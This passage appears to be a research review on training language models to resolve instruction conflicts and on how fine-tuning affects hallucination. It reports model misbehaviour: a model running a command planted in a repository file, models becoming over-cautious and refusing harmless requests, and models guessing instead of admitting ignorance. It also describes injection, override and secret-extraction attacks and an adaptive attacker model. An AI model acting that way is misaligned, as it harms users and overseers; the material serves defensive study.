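To fill the gap, Mu and colleagues had a model write about five conflicting and five compatible user messages for each of 1,850 system prompts. But deliberately made conflicts tend to be easy to check. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (2026) builds its data from constraints that a program can verify, such as language, length, format and forbidden words. Guo and colleagues leave out tasks that a program cannot grade objectively. Annotators for the *ConInstruct* test set rewrote ambiguous conflicts, such as a demand for 150 to 200 words and a brief answer. Chatbot users are at least as likely to write ambiguous conflicts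 as clear ones.

Training sets can lack whole types of conflict this way. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* divides every task into goals, which state what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how to do it. "Summarize this paper in exactly three bullets" has one of each. The paper finds no conflicts between two goals in either OpenAI's IH-Challenge or NVIDIA's HieraSuite, another training set for instruction hierarchies. In a subset of HieraSuite that the researchers used for training, 4,804 examples contain a conflict between a constraint and a goal, and 1,502 contain a conflict between two constraints.

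### InstructGPT and false premises

InstructGPT's developers suspected that the model went along with false premises because few of its training prompts contained any and it generalized poorly to such prompts. They didn't report how many training prompts had false premises. They expected that deliberately collecting difficult examples could greatly reduce the problem, but had not yet tried it.

The explanation is plausible, but InstructGPT's contractors may instead have missed false premises and written answers that accepted them. In that case, prompts with false premises were not rare, and the demonstrations taught the wrong response to them. *CREPE* (2022), a study of questions with false presuppositions, argues that such questions are more common in specialist fields and that recognizing the false presuppositions takes expertise. It gives its figure for questions about language-processing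 papers as a lower bound, because several experts would have found more. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise, but people do not always know what they have missed. An expert-checked count of false premises in the training prompts could distinguish the two explanations.

Neither explanation implies a permanent weakness. According to *MultiHoax* (2025), recent models easily handle the false-premise questions that earlier ones struggled with, so researchers now need subtler questions to test them. This finding doesn't show whether the improvement came from demonstrations, later training or better knowledge of the facts.

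### The number of possible conflicts

A random collection of demonstrations is unlikely to cover conflicts well because there are so many possible cases. For a rough count, suppose there are 20 kinds of constraint, such as a ban on certain words or a required format. (IH-Challenge lists 19 for its simplest tasks.) They form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. With four ranked roles, the two constraints in a pair can be assigned to different roles in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, which gives 190 × 12 = 2,280 cases.

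Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 SFT prompts had contained a conflict. Those 130 prompts could have covered at most 6 percent of the 2,280 cases. The 2,280 is only a rough guide to the size of the problem. It includes some pairs that never clash, such as a ban on emoji and a limit on length, but leaves out conflicts between two constraints of the same kind, conflicts among three or more instructions, and all differences of topic, language and wording. For comparison, McCauley and colleagues built 2,323 conflict scenarios from 48 families of constraints, covering only two of the six possible pairings of roles, system with user and user with tool.

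A large number of cases is a problem only if the model has to learn each one separately. A model that has learned the feasible-set rule can apply it to combinations it has never seen. The more serious concern is that demonstrations of conflicts might teach the model a different rule.

### One demonstration fits several rules

Suppose a shop's system message bans the word "cheap", and a user then asks for an exact quotation of a review that contains it. The demonstrated answer obeys the ban and paraphrases the review. From this, a model could learn that the system message prevails, but it could equally learn that the first instruction prevails, or that a ban on a word prevails over a request for a quotation. The table shows what the three rules predict for this example and three variations.

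| Order of the messages | Obey the system message | Obey the first instruction | Obey the word ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| System bans the word, then user asks for the quotation | Paraphrase | Paraphrase | Paraphrase |
| System asks for the quotation, then user bans the word | Quote | Quote | Paraphrase |
| User asks for the quotation, then system bans the word | Paraphrase | Quote | Paraphrase |
| User bans the word, then system asks for the quotation | Quote | Paraphrase | Paraphrase |

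Even a thousand demonstrations like the first row would not distinguish the three rules, because each predicts every answer correctly. The second row rules out the preference for word bans, and the third rules out the preference for whatever comes first. The fourth rules out both, but it requires a system message that comes after the user's. If a chat format always puts the system message at the beginning, the training data never shows a higher-ranked message coming after a lower-ranked one.

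As in refusal training, the model also needs harmless examples that resemble the ones it should refuse. Guo and colleagues describe the shortcut "if you see a password, refuse" and counter it with tasks in which the system message gives a password but states that it is not confidential, so refusing counts as a failure.

Negative feedback on the same narrow set of conflicts wouldn't determine which of the three rules the model learns, because all three already favor the paraphrase. The data covers too few kinds of conflict, just as the capitals example covered only capitals that were also their countries' largest cities.

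Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that SFT can teach a model such wrong rules. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 2,300 examples with 50 system instructions. In each example, the system message set a task, such as classifying a question, and the user's text could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. The demonstrated answer always treated it as material. After training, the model resisted between 33 and 90 percent of attacks in four test sets where users tried to override the system message or extract secrets from it, compared with at most 10 percent before training.

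The model was following the kinds of task it had seen in system messages during training, whichever message they appeared in, so it only seemed to have learned to respect the system message. When the researchers exchanged the contents of the system and user messages, its answers stayed largely the same. Adding examples with exchanged contents, like the second row of the table, raised resistance to between 72 and 96 percent.

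The model still used a second shortcut, giving priority to text near the beginning of the prompt. Against one simplified attack, it succeeded 100 percent of the time when the system message began with the key instruction, but less than 50 percent when general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant" came first. To check whether the meaning of these remarks caused the drop, the researchers inserted empty filler instead, and in another test changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. In both tests, the model followed its instruction less reliably as the distance from the beginning grew. Training on examples with filler before the key instruction reduced this problem too.

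Wang and colleagues expect new shortcuts to appear as fast as researchers remove them. They suspect this happens because a model receives all messages as one continuous text, with only a few tokens marking where each role begins. Their preferred remedy changes the input instead of the demonstrations. It leaves a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages, which makes the boundary easier to detect.

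They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on OpenAI's earlier work on the instruction hierarchy. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and the researchers added a sentence telling it to ignore those limits. When this sentence came from the user, the fine-tuned model correctly refused 99.8 percent of the time. When it came from the system message, which had the authority to lift the limits, the model still refused 99.2 percent of the time. The original model had refused 100 percent of the time in the first case and 74 percent in the second, so it distinguished the two sources less well after the training, which a test using only attacks from users would not have shown.

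These experiments used older models, and the main experiment used a small, deliberately uniform dataset. They show that SFT can teach a model the wrong rule when the examples fit that rule too, but not that it usually does.

### Whether a few conflicts or a written policy would be enough

A defender of SFT can object that a model does not choose among rules at random. Its pretraining text contains many examples of ranked authority, such as constitutions that override statutes and managers who overrule their staff. A few conflicts in the demonstrations might bring out a rule the model already represents, much as a small number of refusals was enough to make LLaMA decline harmful requests.

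*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* offers some support. Its training pairs are highly artificial. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user asks the model to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Two models trained on such pairs learned something more general than how to edit text, because they got better at handling realistic conflicts in four benchmarks, including conflicts in other languages and in tool results. Performance under conflict, as a percentage of performance without it, rose by 34.3 percentage points for one model and 19.4 for the other.

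However, the set contained thousands of pairs, and each pair also appeared with the system and user instructions swapped. This contrast, shown in the second row of the table, prevents a model from succeeding by favoring certain operations. The researchers also used DPO, so the result may not carry over to SFT. Finally, the system message came before the user message in training, and higher-ranked messages usually come first in realistic conversations too, so the improvement doesn't show whether the models learned to obey the higher-ranked message or the first one.

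A written policy could state in one sentence that rank matters and order does not, which a handful of examples cannot do. The experiment by Wang and colleagues hints at this. The researchers generated the demonstrations with Llama 3 8B Instruct itself, after explicitly telling it to treat the user's text as material for the task. The model could therefore apply the rule to harmless inputs when someone stated it, but the resulting answers alone did not convey the reason behind them, and training on them taught the model shortcuts.

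But stating a rule does not guarantee that a model follows it when other instructions conflict with it. McCauley and colleagues added increasingly explicit guidance to the system message, such as a warning to treat tool results as untrusted. This helped only some models, and the benefit also depended on how the conflicting instruction reached the model. A policy also has to cover cases the feasible-set rule leaves open, such as two incompatible demands from the same user, or a web page containing instructions for a harmless task that nobody requested.

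## How models handle conflicts and what training on them adds

Counting how often a model follows the higher-ranked instruction does not show whether the model respects rank or simply prefers one kind of instruction or text in a particular position. The most informative studies therefore also vary what the instructions ask for and where they appear.

### Which instruction wins

*Control Illusion* gave six models conflicting system and user messages. The type of constraint could matter more than whether it came from the system or the user, so a model might favor one of two formats regardless of which message asked for it. *Control Illusion* also found that a phrase such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did, as Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Position, Role or Label?*.

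In their own experiments, the researchers kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed how it reached the model. In one scenario, the model must produce data for another program, and instructions from five sources each specify a different style for the field names, such as "camelCase" or "snake_case". An automated check identifies which instruction the answer followed. The researchers collected almost 1.9 million replies to 1,080 scenarios from 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They ran most of the models both with and without written reasoning. The table gives each model family's range of results, as a share of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions.

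| Instruction that wins | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| System message, placed first, against a later message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

When two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message, models usually followed the first. When they appeared in separate messages, every model followed the first less often, and Qwen 3 usually followed the later one. A general preference for early or late text therefore doesn't explain both results.

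When a system message at the start of the conversation conflicted with another instruction, every Qwen model followed the other instruction in most cases. The two gpt-oss models, open models that OpenAI trained to prioritize system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages, were tested with a developer message instead and followed it in most conflicts. This suggests that training on the hierarchy works, although the families also differ in chat format and in the software that ran them. The gpt-oss models also often took no action. When such replies count as failures, the larger model obeyed the policy 51 percent of the time and the smaller one 35 percent.

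Laddha and colleagues also sent the same policy in two ways, either in the real system message or as user text labeled as the operator's policy. In tasks that required calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The policy's position is a more ordinary explanation than a reversed instruction hierarchy. Chat formats put tool descriptions in the system message, so a policy there sits beside them, while the labeled version comes after them. No model showed the drop in formatting tasks, which don't involve tools.

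Order also matters when instructions of equal rank conflict, a case the feasible-set rule does not resolve. Guo and colleagues' prompt for a model that monitors another model's answers states that the later of two equally ranked instructions supersedes the earlier one. When both instructions were in a single message, however, the models in Laddha's study mostly followed the earlier one.

Many current models do much better on tests with explicit prohibitions. In July 2026, McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations five times each and reported overall compliance from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. On average, models obeyed the system message over the user in 84.6 percent of cases, and the user over text in a tool result in 69.6 percent. Some conflicts were indirect. A system message might forbid the word "example", and the user might then ask for "a couple of examples".

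When users challenged system messages, models were least likely to follow restrictions on which tools they could call. When the conflicting text came from a tool, models were better at protecting data and refusing unauthorized actions than at keeping the content and purpose of their answers intact. For example, an agent may refuse to make an unauthorized purchase but still let a web page change the language or the facts of its report.

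The average of 84.6 percent doesn't contradict the poor results for Qwen, because the two studies tested different kinds of conflict and different sets of models. McCauley and colleagues use system messages that state a restriction, and some of them add an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. Most of Laddha's scenarios pair two plain instructions that conflict, and a model may treat a later request for "snake_case" as an update to the earlier instruction.

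Users also need to know when the model has dropped their instruction because of a conflict. *ConInstruct* tests whether models can detect conflicting constraints and, separately, how they handle them in an answer. Models that could detect conflicts still rarely mentioned them in their answers. Laddha and colleagues found the same for conflicts between messages. They took the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions and searched them for phrases that mention or hedge a conflict. At most 2.92 percent of any model's replies contained one. A keyword search misses unusual wording, but the true rate would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

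### Better demonstrations and added preferences

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first method for training models on ranked instructions. The method taught OpenAI models to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflicted. It combined SFT with RL from human feedback, so the results cannot show whether SFT alone would have been enough. Mu and colleagues write that the paper gives little information about its data and models.

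Mu and colleagues tested the stages separately on four base models. They used SFT to train one version of each model on about 151,000 examples from SlimOrca, the dataset with generic system messages, and another on an equal number of examples from a better mixture. The mixture included 18,497 answers that GPT-4o had written under realistic system messages. About half of these answered user messages that conflicted with the system message. The mixture also included attempts to override system messages, refusals, tool use and real conversations. The researchers then trained this second version further on about 30,000 preference pairs, using either DPO or a related method, SimPO.

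The table gives the scores for Llama 3 8B on five tests. "Realistic" pairs handwritten requests with system messages from real applications. In "distraction", the conversation is filled with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. "Rules" tests whether users can get a model to break the rules of a game or security task. "Access code" comes from an online game in which players try to steal or bypass a code. In "compatible", the system message constrains the user's task without conflicting with it.

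| Training of Llama 3 8B | Realistic | Distraction | Rules | Access code | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, generic data | 38.9 | 21.2 | 62.9 | 65.7 | 52.1 |
| SFT, better data | 46.0 | 24.6 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| SFT, better data, then SimPO | 48.5 | 28.4 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 63.2 |
| SFT, better data, then DPO | 64.9 | 66.7 | 72.7 | 77.1 | 77.9 |

Better data improved every score by 3 to 10 points with the same method and number of examples, so some of the first model's failures came from its demonstrations rather than from SFT. The comparison does not show that conflicting instructions caused the gains, because the two datasets differ in many other ways. The score on compatible instructions rose by 7.3 points, about as much as the score on realistic requests.

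DPO then produced much larger gains on three of the tests. In about a third of the pairs, the model had already learned to imitate the preferred answer, which came from GPT-4o. The new information was mainly the rejected answer, the worst of three attempts by Mistral 7B, a weaker model that often ignored system messages. Mu and colleagues conclude that negative examples are very effective here, perhaps because an answer either obeys such a rule or breaks it. This is the best evidence from these experiments that imitating good answers doesn't teach a model everything it needs.

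This comparison does not isolate the effect of negative feedback, because DPO also gave the model more training on the preferred answers, and the researchers did not run SFT on those answers for the same number of extra steps. GPT-4o and Mistral 7B also differ in general quality as well as in obedience, so the model may have learned to write more like GPT-4o. The score on compatible instructions rose by 18.5 points, almost as much as the 18.9 points on realistic requests, so much of the gain may reflect closer attention to system messages whether or not there is a conflict.

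How much a model gains from rejected answers depends heavily on how the training method uses them. SimPO used the same preference data as DPO but hardly changed the scores. It made training unstable at learning rates similar to DPO's, so the researchers had to use a much lower one.

Training on demonstrations (SFT) and on preferences (DPO) also had different effects. Mu and colleagues used the same data to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. SFT on the better data raised the model's access-code score from 55.5 to 77.1 but lowered its distraction score from 61.9 to 29.2. DPO without this SFT raised the distraction score to 83.3 but lowered the access-code score to 46.9. SFT followed by DPO raised both scores, to 78.5 on the access code and 81.0 on distraction.

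This model scored higher on all five tests than GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with the methods of Wallace and colleagues, although its small lead on realistic requests could be due to chance. But DPO lowered the rules score of Olmo 2 7B from 76.9 to 69.5 and the access-code score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 63.9 to 54.9.

### Training on competing goals

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* examines whether the kinds of conflict in the training data matter when the method stays the same. The baseline models were trained on 6,306 preference pairs in which a constraint conflicted with a goal or with another constraint. Adding the paper's 9,544 artificial pairs of competing text-processing tasks raised conflict resistance over that baseline by 18.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 10.5 for Gemma4-12B-it.

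Both runs used DPO, so the difference comes from the data, but the larger dataset also meant more training, about 248 steps instead of 99. A run that added the same number of ordinary conflicts instead would have shown how much of the gain came from the new type of conflict and how much from the extra training.

Conflict resistance, the ratio of performance with conflicts to performance without them, can also rise because performance without conflicts falls. If training lowered a model's score without conflicts from 80 to 60 and left its score with conflicts at 40, its resistance would rise from 50 to 67 percent although it handled conflicts no better. Such losses can't explain most of the reported gains, because average accuracy on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. In a few cases resistance exceeded 100 percent, meaning that a model did better on the original task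 when a conflict was present. The researchers regard this as a sign of excessive defensiveness and recommend mixing in examples without conflicts.

The training also improved the model's actions. In one test, a user asked for an analysis of a software repository, and one of its files contained an instruction for the assistant to run an installation command. Before training on competing goals, Qwen3.5-9B tried to run the command. Afterward, it summarized the repository and asked the user whether to run the command.

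Some of what a model learns from the pairs is unrelated to rank. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B produced exactly the right output in only 19.8 percent of the artificial conflicts. When its answer matched neither instruction's correct output, it had chosen the right task but made a mistake in carrying it out in 81 percent of cases, and had chosen the wrong task in only 12 percent. Practice at reversing words or capitalizing letters could improve performance on the artificial conflicts, but it is unlikely to explain better behavior with repositories and product searches.

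The preferred answers in this dataset are the exact outputs of a program, so they could also serve as SFT demonstrations. The results show that a DPO dataset can lack useful kinds of conflict. However, the researchers did not train a model on the preferred answers alone, so the results don't show whether learning from these conflicts requires rejected answers. The preferred answers also never mention the overridden instruction, so they don't train a model to tell the user about it.

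### How IH-Challenge trains a model

Fixed datasets become less useful as a model improves, because it already handles most of their conflicts correctly. Guo and colleagues designed IH-Challenge to produce new conflicts during training.

The researchers begin with a large collection of task templates drafted by a language model. Each template has a high-ranking instruction, an empty space for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that grades the answer. The researchers test each grading program on answers that should pass and answers that should fail, then review the tasks by hand.

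The tasks are deliberately easy, such as producing valid JSON (a common data format) or not revealing a PIN. If a task were hard, a low score could mean that the model had failed at the task itself rather than at resolving the conflict. An attacker could also win by making the task harder, for example by turning a simple counting problem into one with thousands of words.

During training, a separate model without safety restrictions fills the empty space with a message meant to make the trained model break the higher-ranking instruction. It tries a draft on the current version of the trained model, revises it based on the result, and submits a final message after a limited number of attempts. The attacking model never changes, but its messages become harder to resist because it tests them against a model that keeps improving.

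The trained model then writes several answers to the resulting prompt, and RL uses the program's scores to update the model. Guo and colleagues also mix in a small number of other tasks, such as writing and tool use, so that the model keeps those abilities.

The graders are programs because models make mistakes when they grade. In one example, a system message requires the label "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and a developer message asks for the same labels with a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but a model acting as judge ruled that the developer message's attack had succeeded, so RL with that judge would have penalized the right answer.

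Another group of tasks penalizes refusals of harmless requests. For instance, the system message may forbid revealing a secret PIN, while the user asks for a made-up PIN to test some software. The attacking model rewrites the user's request to sound like a violation.

The researchers applied the method to GPT-5-Mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. The table shows some of the individual results.

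| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Instructions hidden in tool results, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Instructions hidden in tool results, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 model | 71% | 66% |

The training did not strengthen every boundary in the hierarchy equally. The score for conflicts between system and developer messages did not change, although it had room to improve, having started at almost the same level as the two that rose to 95 percent. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions stayed almost the same, but chat quality declined a little. Besides the drop in the comparison with o1, a measure of whether users would like the model's style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

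The training also improved safety, although the tasks included no attempts to bypass safety rules. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent without a loss of helpfulness. A plausible reason is that a harmful request then becomes another user instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one.

Guo and colleagues also ran a harder test, with human attackers who could adapt to the model's answers. They paid 127 people to find messages that would make the model break its instructions, with a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. The researchers then used RL to train another model to attack the finished system, and the attacking model's success rate started low and gradually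 climbed.

Training without the harmless requests that look forbidden raised robustness slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 percent, but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 95.0 to 83.1 percent and helpfulness on safety-related requests from 77.3 to 61.3 percent. A benchmark that contained only attacks would have ranked this model higher because it would not have measured either loss.

The gains from IH-Challenge came from a combination of RL, an attacker that adapts to the model, and many new conflicts. Guo and colleagues did not compare this combination with SFT. A developer could use the same attacker to find conflicts that the current model gets wrong and then write SFT demonstrations for them, as DAgger does in other kinds of imitation learning. The results are strong evidence for the whole training method, but they don't show that SFT on the same conflicts would have failed.

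### Whether SFT or its data is at fault

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, ran the comparisons that come closest to answering this. They built a dataset, VerIH, from 7,192 pairs of system and user messages. The messages are compatible in half of the pairs, and in the other half a language model rewrote the user's request to conflict with the system message. For example, one system message requires at least eight highlighted sections. The original user request is for a cheap, healthy meal plan, and the rewritten one adds that the answer should avoid special formatting. The same program can grade both versions by checking for highlighted sections.

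The system message also contains a short hint to reason about how the two messages relate and to prioritize the system message if they conflict. The researchers then train the model with GRPO. The table shows accuracy on conflicts in IHEval, a separate benchmark. One version of the training used an equally large set of compatible prompts.

| Model | No hint or training | Hint only | Hint and RL, compatible prompts | Hint and RL, half conflicts |
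|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 42.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 53.0% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 22.1% | 38.3% |

The last two columns use the same training method and number of examples, but differ in whether the data contain conflicts. Including conflicts added 9 to 16 percentage points in every model. This is the clearest evidence that missing conflicts are a defect in training data. The defect applies to RL as much as to SFT, since RL with only compatible prompts missed most of the possible improvement.

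The estimate is probably a little low, because a language model that checked 500 of the rewritten prompts found no conflict in about an eighth of them. The gains varied with the kind of conflict. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on conversations with several turns rose from 40.6 percent with the hint alone to 84.5 percent with the full training, but accuracy on conflicts involving tools rose only from 33.3 to 38.7 percent.

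Results with the hint also help show whether a written policy could replace training. The hint had almost no effect on the two smallest models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini-reasoning. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger and newer model, it raised accuracy from 71.1 to 91.0 percent, and RL added only another 1.5 points. This model apparently needed little further training to apply the rule once the hint stated it. Laddha and colleagues found limits to this approach when they labeled instructions with numbered priorities. Even with only two priority levels, no model followed the priorities in 95 percent of its usable replies, although the best reached 98.5 percent when the researchers excluded replies that followed neither instruction.

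Zheng and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the same prompts. For SFT, a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote several answers to each prompt, including its reasoning, and 60,000 of these served as demonstrations. One dataset contained only answers that passed the program's check, and another also included failures. They also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The results are for Qwen3-8B and include MATH-500, a mathematics test.

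| Training | Conflicts | Compatible instructions | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 46.5% | 89.0% | 80.9% | 93.4% |
| SFT, correct answers | 65.3% | 84.4% | 67.9% | 75.8% |
| SFT, unfiltered answers | 62.4% | 85.6% | 68.7% | 79.2% |
| SFT with LoRA, unfiltered answers | 66.4% | 84.5% | 78.3% | 85.8% |
| RL | 63.5% | 89.9% | 80.6% | 94.2% |

SFT did as well as RL on conflicts, and two of the three SFT models scored slightly higher. In the access-code game, attackers succeeded in 31.2 percent of attempts against the SFT model trained with LoRA and 32.6 percent against the RL model, compared with 49.1 percent before training. A model can therefore learn to handle these conflicts from suitable demonstrations, without any answer being marked as bad.

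RL's advantage in this experiment was that it preserved the model's existing abilities. SFT on correct answers lowered the model's score by 13 points on MMLU and almost 18 on MATH-500, while RL left both scores about the same. Zheng and colleagues describe SFT as weaker on these grounds, which is reasonable for a developer choosing between the two finished models. But the SFT model imitated a different model's reasoning, while the RL model learned from its own answers. LoRA avoided much of the damage with the same unfiltered demonstrations, so imitation does not always harm a model to the same degree.

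RL can fail too. When Zheng and colleagues turned off written reasoning during training, Qwen3-14B still handled 62.1 percent of conflicts correctly but responded properly to only 12.8 percent of harmless requests in a safety test. The reward evidently did not discourage the model from becoming far too cautious.

These experiments give little support to the idea that SFT cannot teach a model to resolve conflicts. The strongest evidence against relying on demonstrations alone is still the large gain Mu and colleagues got from DPO, though it is uncertain what produced it. To help explain the damage to general abilities, the experiments would also need to test SFT on Qwen3-8B's own successful answers to the VerIH prompts. If the model's mathematics score held up, the damage would be due to copying gpt-oss-120b. If the score fell as far as before, SFT itself would be the more likely cause.

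## Why imitating true answers can teach a model to guess

A reader can spot an instruction conflict in a prompt but can't tell from a question whether a particular model knows the answer. The argument that SFT teaches models to make things up depends on this difference, and it applies even when every demonstration is true.

### Kinds of false statement

Suppose someone asks a model when a little-known painter was born. If the base model never learned the date, any date it gives is a guess. If the base model could state the date and the fine-tuned model gets it wrong, fine-tuning has damaged or hidden information the base model had. If the prompt contains a biography of the painter and the model's summary includes a date that the biography doesn't give, that date is unsupported by the text, even if it is true.

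Schulman divided hallucinations differently in his Berkeley lecture, into two types. The Decoder reports that one is "pattern completion behavior", in which a model fails to express uncertainty, fails to question a premise, or continues an earlier mistake. The other is guessing wrong. The types overlap, since a model that invents a birth date has both guessed wrong and failed to mention that it was guessing. But the division is useful because a model can learn to admit uncertainty without learning any more birth dates.

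The argument about SFT concerns facts the model never knew. It has four premises:

- A base model knows some facts and not others.
- The person who writes a demonstration cannot see which facts the model knows.
- SFT raises the probability of the written answer in both cases.
- What carries over from the unknown cases to new questions is the habit of answering without knowledge.

### Two questions about films

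Schulman's examples were two questions about films. One asks for the genre of Star Wars, and the answer is "Sci-Fi". The base model already knows this, so the demonstration only teaches it to give the answer when asked. The other asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. Suppose that the answer, "Solo", did not appear in the pretraining text. (The question makes it easier to guess than most answers, but the reasoning is the same for harder ones.)

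An example with invented numbers illustrates what SFT does with each. Every reply is a single token, and the base model gives "Sci-Fi" a probability of 0.80. On the Han Solo question, it gives half its probability to "I'm not sure" and divides the other half equally among 25 film titles, so "Solo" gets 0.02. Training pushes a demonstrated token up by one minus its probability, which is 0.20 for "Sci-Fi" and 0.98 for "Solo", so it pushes almost five times as hard on the answer the model doesn't know.

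The model can lower its loss on the Han Solo question by storing the title, which could bring the loss from 3.91 to almost zero but helps with only one fact. It can also move the probability of "I'm not sure" to film titles in general. That doubles the probability of "Solo" to 0.04 and lowers the loss to 3.22, although the model still can't identify the correct film. This reduction is smaller, but the same change lowers the loss on every demonstration that answers a question whose answer the model hasn't learned, so the effects add up.

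If the dataset contained only facts the model already knew, it would fit two rules equally well, "answer if you know" and "always answer". Demonstrations that answer questions the model doesn't know the answer to fit only the second rule. Removing them would therefore remove evidence for "always answer", but it wouldn't teach the model when to decline.

SFT also trains a model to withhold an answer it knows if the demonstration says "I don't know." Goldberg expects this to happen when developers train one model on the answers of another that knows different things.

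### How well the premises hold

A model knows some facts and not others, but there is no sharp boundary between the two. A model asked the same question 12 times may answer correctly five times, so researchers have to choose how often it must be right to count as knowing the answer.

A contractor who writes demonstrations normally can't tell what the model knows, but a developer can find out by first asking the base model each training question and sorting the questions by how well it does. Goldberg concludes that developers must use RL for questions that a model has to answer from memory, and says his argument "provably holds". This conclusion is too strong because it assumes that nobody tests the model before writing the demonstrations.

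It follows directly from the loss that SFT raises the probability of the written answer in both cases, but the premise about what carries over to new questions needs experiments. Goldberg allows that the model may instead memorize the unknown answer. He considers this harmless but not very useful, since a model has to answer many questions that were not in its training data.

### Changing the answers to unknown questions

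In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested what a model carries over from finetuning by changing only the answers attached to questions that the base model, Llama 2 7B, did badly on. To identify these questions in TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, they drew 12 answers to each question from the base model and counted the wrong ones. For MMLU, which is multiple choice, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct option.

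They predicted that the model would learn an intelligent "blind guess". If nothing in a question helps a model predict the answer, its loss is lowest when the probability it gives each answer matches how often that answer occurs among the unknown examples. With four equally common options, it should put 25 percent on each, for an average loss of log 4, or 1.39. If half of these examples have the answer B and half have C, it can reduce the loss to log 2, or 0.69, by splitting its probability equally between those two.

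The experiment on MMLU used these two distributions. On familiar test questions, both models favored the correct option. As the questions became less familiar, one model's predictions approached an even spread over all four options, and the other's approached an even split between B and C.

On TriviaQA, the researchers compared three sets of demonstrations:

| Answers in the training data | Behavior as test questions become less familiar |
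|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| True answers to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned at random | No change in how often the model says "I don't know" |

The random-assignment control shows that a model doesn't learn when to abstain just from seeing the phrase often. The phrase has to be attached to questions the model can't answer, which is the basis of abstention training.

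These results are strong evidence that the answers a model is trained to give to unknown questions affect how it answers unknown questions later, but weaker evidence that SFT *increases* guessing. All three TriviaQA datasets contain the unknown questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model trained only on familiar ones would have guessed less. The test questions also came from the same source as the training questions, whereas chatbot users ask about a much wider range of topics.

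The same study shows that RL can also teach guessing. In one version, a correct answer earned 2 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. A model with probability p of being right then averages 5p − 3 points by guessing, which beats the −3 for abstaining whenever p is above zero. In another version, abstaining scored 0, so guessing was better on average only when p was above 0.6. As questions became less familiar, the first reward led to random guesses and the second to abstentions. RL therefore gives the result Goldberg wants only if a wrong answer scores lower than an admission of ignorance. *Concept Tokens* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that hallucinations persist partly because training and evaluation reward plausible guesses over admitting uncertainty.

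Reward models can also misjudge unfamiliar answers. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar examples in the training data were correct answers, the reward model increasingly predicted that unfamiliar answers were correct, including false ones, and it made the opposite mistake when those examples were all wrong answers. They found that overestimates did more harm than underestimates in later RL, because overestimates reward the language model for claims that the reward model cannot check.

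### Answers written with outside information

If unknown facts in the demonstrations encourage guessing, more accurate demonstrations could make a model less accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FLAME* by having Llama 2 7B write training biographies of 500 people, either from memory or with text retrieved by a search system. They then tested the trained models on 183 people, using an automated method that splits each biography into claims and checks them individually.

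| Model | Factuality score | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with retrieved text | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies with retrieved text | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, both answers from memory | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieved text preferred to memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

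The score is based on the share of claims that are correct, and the claim counts are averages per biography. SFT on the more accurate biographies produced the less accurate model, as the argument predicts. But the two SFT models differ by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance in a test of 183 people. Most of the false claims were also present before any fine-tuning.

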